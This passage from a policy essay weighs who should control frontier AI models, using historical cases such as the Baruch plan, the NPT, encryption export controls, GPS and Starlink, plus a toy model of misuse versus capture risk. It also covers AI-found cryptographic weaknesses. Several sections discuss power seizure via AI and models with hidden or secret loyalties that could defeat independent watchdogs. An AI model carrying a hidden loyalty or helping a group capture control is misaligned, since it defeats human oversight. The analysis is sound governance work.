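Gomes argues that restricting open models can make the world less safe, which he calls the open-weight paradox. People denied an approved model turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services or providers outside Western rules, where auditors see less of what they do. The restriction also hurts poorer countries most, since many can't train a large model but can adapt a small published one on ordinary servers.

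His evidence supports only part of this. In a Gartner survey, 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. That shows staff get around workplace bans, but those tools include ordinary chatbots whose providers keep logs. Gomes also points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. This shows that determined buyers will evade a hardware ban, and a file is easier to smuggle than a chip. Neither example shows how many people would use open models in secret if a government restricted them, or how many would accept a monitored service instead.

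Gomes accepts that a monitored service with subsidised access would keep more users where auditors can see them. He still prefers to publish the weights and put the safeguards in the chips. That would preserve wide access, but it relies on FlexHEG chips, which have the drawbacks already described.

Toh and Jain would instead match access to danger, through three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** covers weaker models, which developers could publish for anyone to use.
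- **AI for Exploration** covers stronger models for research and business, with registration and monitoring that tighten as ability rises.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the strongest models. Vetted organisations could use them through a recorded service, and nobody could download them.

A model goes in the highest tier that any of its features qualifies it for, so a fairly modest model that can act alone for long periods might still count as frontier AI. Toh and Jain's best argument is that a developer's test results may not apply to any of the versions other people create after publication by retraining the model, combining it with other models or connecting it to new tools. Gomes objects that customers can also strip safeguards from closed models where the provider lets them do their own training. Toh and Jain reply that the provider can detect this and cut the customer off.

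That reply is convincing about misuse by outsiders but less reassuring about capture, because a group seeking control would also want the power to cut off customers. Toh and Jain propose that regulators such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, run the tiers. In the United States, that institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic. The frontier tier would be safer if legislatures, courts and opposition parties had a guaranteed place in it.

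The top tier would also cover only developers in countries that adopted it. If the United States kept its frontier weights private and China did not, people could still download a model of similar general ability a few months later. Interconnects argues that it is safest for closed models to lead open ones by several months, and predicts that a heavier crackdown on open models would delay the risks only slightly. That seems right for cyberattacks, as long as defenders use the time. For capture, the lead needs to be measured from the day a company's own staff begin using a model, a date outsiders rarely know.

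## Who gained from earlier controlled technologies

Since 1945, governments have had to decide several times whether to share a powerful technology, ration it or keep it to themselves. Five cases are relevant to AI: nuclear weapons, encryption, satellite navigation, communications satellites, and the Starlink internet service in Ukraine.

| Technology | What the controls restricted | Who decided | Did control hold? | Who gained |
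|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Bombs and the material for them | Mainly the first nuclear powers | Mostly | The five recognised powers, and countries whose neighbours stayed non-nuclear |
| Encryption | The strength of exported products | The US government | No | Intelligence agencies, for some years |
| GPS | The accuracy of the civilian signal | The US president and military | No | The US military at first, then almost everyone |
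| Intelsat | Ownership of satellites linking continents | Member countries, with votes weighted by use | For over a decade | The United States most, but also its allies and poorer countries |
| Starlink in Ukraine | Where the service worked | SpaceX, and above all Elon Musk | Yes | Ukraine, though Musk gained a say in its war |

### The plan for international ownership of the atom

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up on certain conditions. The offer grew out of the U.S. State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Its consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, believed that inspectors could never police atomic energy if national governments ran the mines and plants. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the uranium and do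 all the dangerous work itself.

Under the plan, the authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country would be left with all of them if the UN broke down. The plan therefore relied on joint control, with a rough form of parallel access as the fallback.

Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a tougher version to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he explained that public ownership would simplify inspection, because if only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else running one was breaking the rules. The authority also had to be "the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge", or it might not recognise misuse. Under the plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would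 stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the system was working.

The order of these steps favoured the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call it a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have had to start by revealing its uranium resources, while the United States would have given up little in the early stages and could have walked away partway through. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. All bombs would be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect, each country would set its own penalties for violations, and the UN Security Council veto would remain.

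In December the commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan. A fairer order of steps might not have saved it. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers. Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American side was also negotiating only for propaganda. The two countries had fewer than 20 atomic bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear warheads by 1959.

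A developer or government that offered to share control of its models only after everyone else had opened their data centres would be repeating Baruch's offer. Its rivals would have good reason to suspect that it would never share control.

### A treaty with two classes of member

Countries settled for a much less ambitious bargain in 1968. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

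The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty places lighter duties on the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes than on its other members. The five promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty doesn't require them to accept inspections. Any amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so each of the five can block a change to its own privileges.

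Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that preserving this hierarchy was part of the purpose. American officials feared that the bomb would help weaker countries resist American pressure, and Soviet officials had similar worries. The scholar Hedley Bull, whom Cameron quotes, saw the period's arms agreements as serving the superpowers' shared interest in "the existing distribution of power". But officials also feared that a regional nuclear war could draw in both superpowers and endanger everyone, so the rules could protect the rest of the world while also serving the superpowers' interests.

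The number of nuclear states has stayed far below early forecasts. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes the dispute over how much of this is due to the treaty. Sceptics say that most members never wanted the bomb, so the treaty only recorded a choice they had already made. The 13 quantitative studies discussed in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reached varied results, so statistics haven't settled the dispute.

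The best evidence for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that, according to CSIS, no country has built a bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections. The treaty allows members to withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea withdrew three years before its first test.

Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb. In 1991, coalition forces found that it had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms needed for a bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had been checking that the sites Iraq declared were not making weapons, which the agency calls checking "correctness". After 1991 the agency also committed itself to looking for sites that countries had not declared, which it calls checking "completeness". Even so, it largely missed a secret site in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

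Anyone inspecting an AI company would face the same two tasks, because even correct logs can leave out a hidden copy of the weights.

The treaty has done far less to limit the countries that already had the bomb. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the nine nuclear states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and that Russia and the United States held about 83% of the usable ones. New START, which limited those two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February.

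In May 2026, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended a review conference without agreement for the third time running. The American delegate blamed Iran. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final draft dropped an earlier statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

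An AI treaty that froze the list of frontier developers might similarly slow the spread of dangerous models while leaving the developers on the list unchecked. To guard against capture, the treaty would need to require inspections of those developers from the start. Their special status should also expire unless the other members renewed it, because under a rule like the NPT's they could veto any attempt to remove it.

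### Encryption made weak for foreigners

The US government had a strong reason to restrict encryption, because intercepted messages were one of its main sources of information about adversaries for much of the twentieth century. It treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export laws, and the NSA sometimes pressured researchers. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes an NSA employee unofficially warning a professional body that a conference talk by Stanford researchers could break export law. The researchers consulted their university's lawyers and the talk went ahead.

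The web made the policy much harder to sustain, because ordinary shoppers now needed encryption too. In the mid-1990s American companies typically sold browsers with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer testing a billion keys a second could try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, but would need around 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key.

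Foreigners could avoid the weak version by writing their own software, since the mathematics was public, or by copying an American program. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet after 1991. US authorities investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. His supporters also printed the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned it.

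The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government loosened its export controls in stages. It first relaxed the rules for products that let the authorities recover the key, an idea related to the Clipper chip. In 1998 it eased controls on 56-bit products, and in September 1999 it announced that companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. The final rules appeared on 14 January 2000. Diffie and Landau report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that the computer industry saw these rules as a victory.

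The weak ciphers outlived the policy. In 2015 Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, described an attack called Logjam that used them:

1. A browser asks a website for a normal encrypted connection.
2. An attacker between the two changes the request so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
3. The website, which still supports the old standard, replies with a weak key exchange.
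4. The browser can't tell that anyone has changed its request, and accepts.
5. The attacker breaks the weak exchange, using calculations made in advance, and reads the traffic.

The researchers could break the encryption on connections to about 7% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular. American users were vulnerable too, although the export rules were supposed to leave them with strong encryption. Bhargavan warned in a talk that obsolete cryptography can still cause harm decades later.

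Intelligence agencies probably gained easier access to foreign messages for some years. American companies lost sales, and users everywhere got a weakness that lasted much longer than the benefit. A hidden off switch in AI chips, or a setting to disable a model's safeguards, could also remain after people had forgotten why it was there.

Ending the controls on encryption benefited most people because encryption is mainly defensive. A bank with better encryption doesn't threaten others. Model weights can be used to repair software or attack it, so distributing them as freely would carry more risk.

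### The deliberate error in GPS

The US military built GPS for its own forces and gave civilians a less accurate signal. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the satellites broadcast slightly false timing information. A receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive. The signals travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so small timing errors could make a civilian receiver's position wrong by as much as 100 metres. Military receivers had a key that removed the error.

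Civilians found a way to correct the deliberate error in GPS signals without the decryption key. A receiver at a precisely surveyed spot, such as on a harbour wall, can measure the error in each satellite's signal. If a satellite appears to be 60 metres farther away than it is, the harbour can broadcast that figure, and ships nearby can subtract 60 metres from their own measurement. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was broadcasting such corrections, so one part of the government was removing an error that another part had added. The military had switched the error off during the 1991 Gulf War, because it was short of military receivers and many soldiers were using civilian ones.

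President Clinton ended the policy in May 2000 and announced that the United States could now deny GPS signals in a particular region when its security required it. Everyone else got a much better service, but it still depended on the US government's permission.

Other powers didn't want to rely on that permission. Russia already had its own system, GLONASS. The European Union's Galileo began offering services in 2016, and China completed the global version of BeiDou in 2020. Prestige and military needs helped justify the expense, but the Europeans and Chinese kept building for years after the United States removed the deliberate error from GPS signals, so they evidently still objected to depending on one owner even with better accuracy.

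Most new phones can now use several satellite navigation systems, so if the United States cut off civilian GPS in some region, users there would lose much less than they would have in 2000. People outside the United States never got a vote on GPS policy, but the alternatives reduced what the US government could do with GPS.

Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 and public Fable 5 divide users much as GPS once did. An equally good rival model would limit Anthropic's power over its customers more than a promise to treat them fairly would.

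### Intelsat and the weighted vote

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines a satellite system that several countries owned together. In the early 1960s, the United States led in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. The telephone company AT&T was planning one, but officials expected it to serve mainly rich countries. The US government wanted to win over poorer countries in the Cold War, so in 1964 it founded Intelsat with Canada, Japan, Australia and several European nations.

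Members paid for the satellites, shared the returns and had free access to the technical information. Their votes depended on how much they used the system. The United States started with about 60% and could never fall below 50.5%, so it could block any decision, but it needed another 12.5% of the vote to pass fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the Americans also needed some support from Europe. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the extra requirement for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5%, which those three countries could supply without Europe.

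In practice, Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent in time for the 1969 moon landing. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40% and began moving management away from COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

Poorer countries benefited from Intelsat's pricing rules, which prevented it from charging them more than rich countries. When competition forced prices down in rich countries, prices fell for poorer countries too. But Intelsat kept losing business to regional satellites and undersea cables, and the US government had less reason to support it after the Cold War. Its members privatised it in 2001.

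Forethought presents early Intelsat as a possible design for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. It doesn't claim that such a project is desirable, but it thinks allies would have more bargaining power than in 1964, because the United States relies on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them.

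The Intelsat model could be much less attractive for AI because of timing. Intelsat's other members initially accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate, and they waited nine years for the new terms. If AI gave its controllers a decisive advantage within three years, a better deal after nine would help the other members very little. The stronger voting rules would need to apply from the beginning.

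Intelsat also never had to restrain its members' most dangerous uses of satellites, because their armed forces built separate systems. The same AI model could write business software and plan a military campaign, so the voting rules would have to cover both uses.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* says most of the benefit would come from a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to "slide into a dictatorship". These aims conflict, because a monopoly removes any alternative supplier and protection against capture then depends entirely on the voting rules. Intelsat's votes belonged to countries, so an American opposition party would have had none.

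### Starlink in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and a cyberattack that morning disabled many of the satellite modems Ukrainians relied on. Two days later a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk for help, and Musk's company SpaceX switched on its Starlink service within hours. Starlink soon became central to Ukraine's military communications, which gave one company leverage over a country's defence.

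How Musk used his control over Starlink is partly in dispute. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that in 2022 Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian naval drone attack. Musk replied that the service had never been on there and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction. In both versions, Musk made the decision and the drones had no connection.

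Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered a shutdown in autumn 2022 over areas Ukraine was trying to retake, and that Ukrainian troops lost contact as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The allegation is more serious because it involves cutting off a service that soldiers were already using.

Musk said he refused the Crimea request because he didn't want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. A private company also has no general duty to support a foreign military operation. But Ukraine couldn't appeal, and it had no published map of where its forces could rely on coverage. As in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, fixed limits agreed in advance would have been better than decisions about individual operations.

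In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had contracted SpaceX to provide Starlink in Ukraine. The contract put part of the service on a firmer legal footing but also gave Washington more influence over it. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on minerals. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, denied it. If the report was right, some of Musk's power over Ukraine's access had passed to the American president.

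Ukraine had no comparable alternative to Starlink. In 2025 the closest European substitute, Eutelsat's OneWeb, had roughly 650 satellites, while Starlink had more than 7,000. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, now also owns a frontier AI developer, so a future customer could depend on it for both communications and AI models.

### Where the comparisons break down

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another, as with encryption software. Gomes notes that by 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, far too many for one country to recall. But a frontier model needs a rack of expensive chips, whereas the encryption program PGP ran on an ordinary home computer.

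Chips are closer to enriched uranium, since both are physical goods that inspectors can count. But chips are used throughout the economy, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments could control the nuclear supply chain with fairly little disruption to industry. The computing power needed for a given AI capability has also fallen sixfold a year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that its plans would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly, and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that they have.

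A country that can strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from building more bombs. SIPRI estimates that China has around 620 warheads, a small fraction of America's arsenal, and they are still a deterrent. But Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more powerful AI stops being useful, so a group with the second-best model may not be safe from a group with the best one.

The five cases can't establish a success rate. They were chosen because they are well documented and raise useful questions, and a different five might look better or worse. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the Baruch negotiations are a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people made their decisions more than how the negotiations ended.

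### What made the controllers answerable

Shared ownership, inspection and alternative suppliers each limited the people in charge in at least some of these cases. The United States had to win allied votes at Intelsat, inspection made it harder for most countries to build a bomb in secret, and alternative suppliers reduced Washington's power over people who navigate by satellite. Musk faced none of these limits over Ukraine in 2022 and could decide on Starlink coverage in the middle of an operation.

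Each limit also failed to cover the area where the controller was strongest. Intelsat's founders guaranteed the United States a majority in the early years, when members chose the kind of satellite to build. Inspectors under the NPT have no right to examine the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Europeans had no full equivalent of their own to GPS until long after they had come to depend on it.

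These checks also arrived slowly. The IAEA began looking properly for undeclared sites more than 20 years after the NPT took effect. Galileo's first services came 16 years after Clinton removed the error from GPS. Open-weight AI developers have been much faster, but they lack the leading companies' chips and unreleased models. To restrain those companies, an alternative supplier would need both before one of them pulled far ahead.

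## The trade-off between preventing misuse and preventing capture

A second supplier can restrain the first, but it also gives more people access to the same dangerous abilities. Keeping an ability away from terrorists, on the other hand, leaves whoever guards it with sole use of it. How many people should have an ability depends on which danger is greater, and the answer is different for designing a virus than for planning an election campaign.

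### Nobody, one, a few or everyone

Forethought compares the risk of a coup with the risk that a dangerous ability will spread to terrorists or foreign adversaries (proliferation). The table gives Forethought's reasoning in words.

| Who can use the ability | Risk of a coup | Risk from proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Low, if nobody can get round the safeguards | Low, on the same condition |
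| One actor | Very high | Low |
| A few trusted actors | Much lower, because they can check one another | Somewhat higher |
| Everyone | Lowest | High for the most dangerous abilities, negligible for most others |

Forethought strongly recommends against letting only one actor hold a dangerous ability. It proposes sharing such abilities with auditors, AI safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, and having several parties monitor what these holders do.

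A model that refuses to use an ability for anyone still has that ability. If one executive can remove the refusals, that executive becomes the only user. A developer can avoid this by not building the model. Toh and Jain want a limit on what developers build, set above their top tier, beyond which no access rules would make a system acceptable. But that works only if every developer able to build such a system respects the limit.

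### A toy model

A small calculation illustrates how reducing the risk of misuse can raise the risk of capture, and vice versa. All its probabilities are invented, so it doesn't estimate the size of any real risk.

Suppose n organisations hold the same ability, and each can use it without the others' consent. Each has a probability p of misusing it, perhaps because an employee sells access to a criminal gang. Each also has a probability q of falling under the control of a group that wants power. That group succeeds only if it controls all n organisations, because any one it doesn't control can stop it.

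If all these events are independent, the chance that no holder misuses the ability is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The chance that every holder falls is q^n. Adding the two gives:

total risk ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^n + q^n

The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases with both misuse and capture. The table uses p = 0.001 and q = 0.2.

| Holders | Chance of misuse | Chance of capture | Total risk |
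|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 4% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | Almost zero | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | Almost zero | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost zero | 63% |

Most of the benefit comes from adding a second holder, and the combined risk of misuse and capture is lowest with five. Each holder after the fifth adds to the risk of misuse and barely reduces the risk of capture.

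The best number of holders changes little with p. It would be three if each holder were ten times as likely to misuse the ability, and six if each were a tenth as likely. With 1,000 holders, the chance of misuse changes far more, from near certainty in the first case to about 10% in the second.

The formula doesn't cover an ability that nobody is supposed to use, but the same numbers give a rough comparison. If one person gets round the safeguards, the risk is 20.1%, the same as with a single holder. Locking everyone out is safer than having five holders only if the chance of such a breach is below about 2.6%. The real threshold would probably be lower, since a person who breaks in is more likely than most to want power.

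### One authority over every holder

A single authority may also be able to command all the holders at once. If the probability of this is r, the chance of capture becomes r + (1 − r)q^n. When r is 5%, the chance is 24% with one holder and just over 5% with five. With 1,000 holders it is still 5%, because adding holders reduces only the second term.

As with the split key, adding another American company would therefore help much less than adding a holder abroad.

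### What the model leaves out

The total counts an act of misuse as equal in harm to capture, which is plainly wrong for most computer crime. If capture is 100 times worse, the one act of misuse expected from 1,000 holders is as bad as a 1% chance of capture, much better than the 20% chance with a single holder. For an engineered pandemic, misuse could be as bad as capture or worse, and having 1,000 holders would be reckless.

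The assumption that one free holder of the model can stop a captor is optimistic. A university with the same model as OpenAI but a tiny fraction of its chips might see the capture happening and be unable to do anything about it.

Holders may also fail together without anyone ordering them to. Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that failures can become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models. If five watchdogs all use one developer's model and that model has a secret loyalty, the five count as one holder.

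The model also omits theft. If each holder has a 2% chance of losing the weights to a thief, five holders have a nearly 10% chance that at least one copy is stolen. Nor does the model account for beneficial uses of an ability, such as repairing a hospital's software, or for change over time. Five holders may be the right number in January but too few by June, once defenders have fixed the worst flaws.

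### Biology and cyber offence

A single person or group with access to a powerful AI model could use it to carry out a biological attack that kills millions, and vaccines take months to make and distribute. Few people need a model's help with the most dangerous biological work. A virus is also a poor tool for taking over a country because it would infect the attackers' own supporters, although a group with the only vaccine could blackmail others. These are reasons to give very few people or groups access to such help.

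It is less clear how much AI adds to the danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

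That is reassuring about beginners using the models of the time. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and models have improved a lot since. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who already have the laboratory skills that beginners lack.

The few holders should still include more than one institution, so that somebody outside a laboratory can check what it is making.

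Cyber offence needs a different approach because defenders use the same abilities to find and fix flaws. An attack can do a lot of damage, but most victims recover, and flaws stay fixed once repaired. Forethought proposes giving powerful cyber abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, especially at AI developers and in the military, and then sharing them more widely. Project Glasswing followed much the same order.

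A defender who finds a flaw can exploit it instead of reporting it, so Forethought also wants several parties to monitor defensive work. Such monitoring matters most at the start, when only a few organisations can find the flaws.

Defenders have little time. In June 2026 intelligence officials warned that "The timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) describes an August open letter whose signatories expected more frequent and more complicated attacks in the following months and urged organisations to use the "defenders' window" to repair weaknesses that had built up for years.

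Once criminals can download a model with a given ability, as they already can for attacks on unpatched browsers, keeping that ability from a small security firm protects nobody. Restrictions make sense only for what published models still cannot do.

### Advice, persuasion and AI research

Good political advice is useful to a plotter mainly when opponents don't have it. A model that could find the weak points in a constitution would help a president get around the courts, but it would also help the courts anticipate the plan. A criminal gang would gain little from it. Forethought would therefore make such abilities public wherever possible. If a developer holds one back, Forethought wants trusted outsiders, including people from several political parties, to get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives.

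Forethought puts persuasion in the same group, but there is a stronger case for restricting it. A court can use a good AI adviser to protect itself against a president who has one, but having a persuasive chatbot doesn't protect a voter from someone else's. If both parties use persuasive chatbots, they both manipulate the voter.

Publishing a general model may not equalise this ability either. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign with money and data could therefore start from the same public model as its rivals and privately build a much more persuasive version.

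A better approach would leave ordinary writing help open to everyone and require large political campaigns to disclose the chatbots they use, which outsiders could then test. Forethought also wants rules against AI systems secretly influencing people. These would cover a government chatbot that answers questions about benefits while nudging people towards the governing party.

AI research is the hardest case because it produces all the other abilities. A group that is far ahead in it can build models that are better at hacking and strategy, and a model with a hidden loyalty. Forethought proposes sharing this ability with employees on several teams, auditors and AI safety institutes, and making sure that no team or group of executives has much more of it than anyone else. This would cover access to compute as well as models, and projects that use a lot of compute would need more people to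 sign off.

Publishing it would mostly help those who already have chips, including rival governments, and would let many more people remove a model's safeguards. But Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that research skill now matters a great deal. Auditors who lack it may be unable to find what the leading company has hidden.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Code-breaking combines several of these problems, and AI models can already help with it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher.

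Neither attack affected a system in use, so Anthropic could publish both attacks safely. Outsiders could also check them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that checking the HAWK attack was easy because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys.

The companies treated their next discoveries very differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

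*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been under way since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause the work. VandeHei wasn't sure that all three had paused, but *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that they did.

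### Who gained from the secret

Knowledge of the weaknesses spread outwards in stages, and each group got less of it than the one before.

| Who | What they had by 5 December | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own methods | Protect their systems early, or develop an attack |
| The US government | The companies' private reports | Protect its networks, or gather intelligence |
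| The British government | A classified warning from the United States | Check its own plans |
| Cloudflare, which protects many websites | A briefing, according to its chief executive | Plan its upgrades |
| Everyone else | A warning that named no algorithms | Upgrade everything, or guess what to replace first |

The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can gain from a weakness even while urging people to fix it. In its notice, quoted in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), the agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. An American agency with the method could do the same to them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that it is also secret whether the NSA knew of the weaknesses before the companies did.

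A practical attack could greatly help someone planning to seize power. It might expose the private messages of judges and opposition leaders. If it worked against digital signatures, the attacker could also make a malicious software update look genuine or forge the approvals that protect a jointly controlled model. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the findings this way, and according to VandeHei, the companies did not yet have a complete break.

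### What publication would have risked

Organisations can fix an ordinary software flaw with an update, but to fix a weakness in the mathematics, they must replace the algorithm everywhere it is used. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have plenty of engineers, aim to move their systems to new standards in the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Publishing the methods in December would have given foreign intelligence services years to use them.

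Ordinary criminals were a smaller worry. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect them to be able to exploit the discovery. About 70% of British internet traffic already used the new protection. But no upgrade can protect messages that a spy recorded years ago, which stay safe only until someone else finds the method.

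That may not take long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledge in a joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Secrecy therefore gained time, but nobody knows how much.

Withholding the methods was reasonable, but the case for withholding the names of the algorithms is weaker. Naming them would have told attackers where to look, but outsiders were already working out which ones they were. According to Soghoian, one respected developer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used kind of public-key cryptography. Meanwhile, hospitals and small companies had to plan an expensive upgrade based on rumours. Soghoian fears that a rushed migration will cause outages.

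The warnings also moved markets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity stocks rose sharply before the two companies gave an explanation. Anyone who knew about the findings in advance could have made a large profit, although no one has reported that anyone did.

### Clearances for code-breaking

The NSA is considering rules that would keep such findings secret for longer. It might require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and ask to see the results first. It might also limit what commercial AI users can do to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

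*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limiting researchers could leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. The toy model suggests a further objection to requiring government clearances. They would reduce p, the chance that a researcher leaks or misuses a method, but raise r, the chance that one authority controls everyone who has it, because officials could cut researchers off, making them less independent of the government.

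VandeHei compares the NSA's existing role to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He still considers its handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive, and he is probably right as far as defence against China is concerned. But a future president could use the same hidden process to keep a discovery for the White House, and Congress and the public might not find out.

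People outside the intelligence agencies could help make the decision without publishing anything. *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026) describes the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which cryptographers set up in November to assess results found by AI. Schneier also stresses that a publishable result can be far from one that breaks the encryption on real traffic, and outside experts could help officials tell the two apart. The government already has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics behind encryption.

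### Surveillance, preparation or openness

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, makes the best-known argument for strict control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had been easy to make at home. Someone among billions of people would have used one, even if almost everyone else was decent.

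This is the right-hand end of the toy model, where n is so large that even a tiny p leads to disaster. Bostrom concludes that a world facing such a technology would need extremely effective policing, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone, and stronger global governance. He recognises that a despot could abuse these powers.

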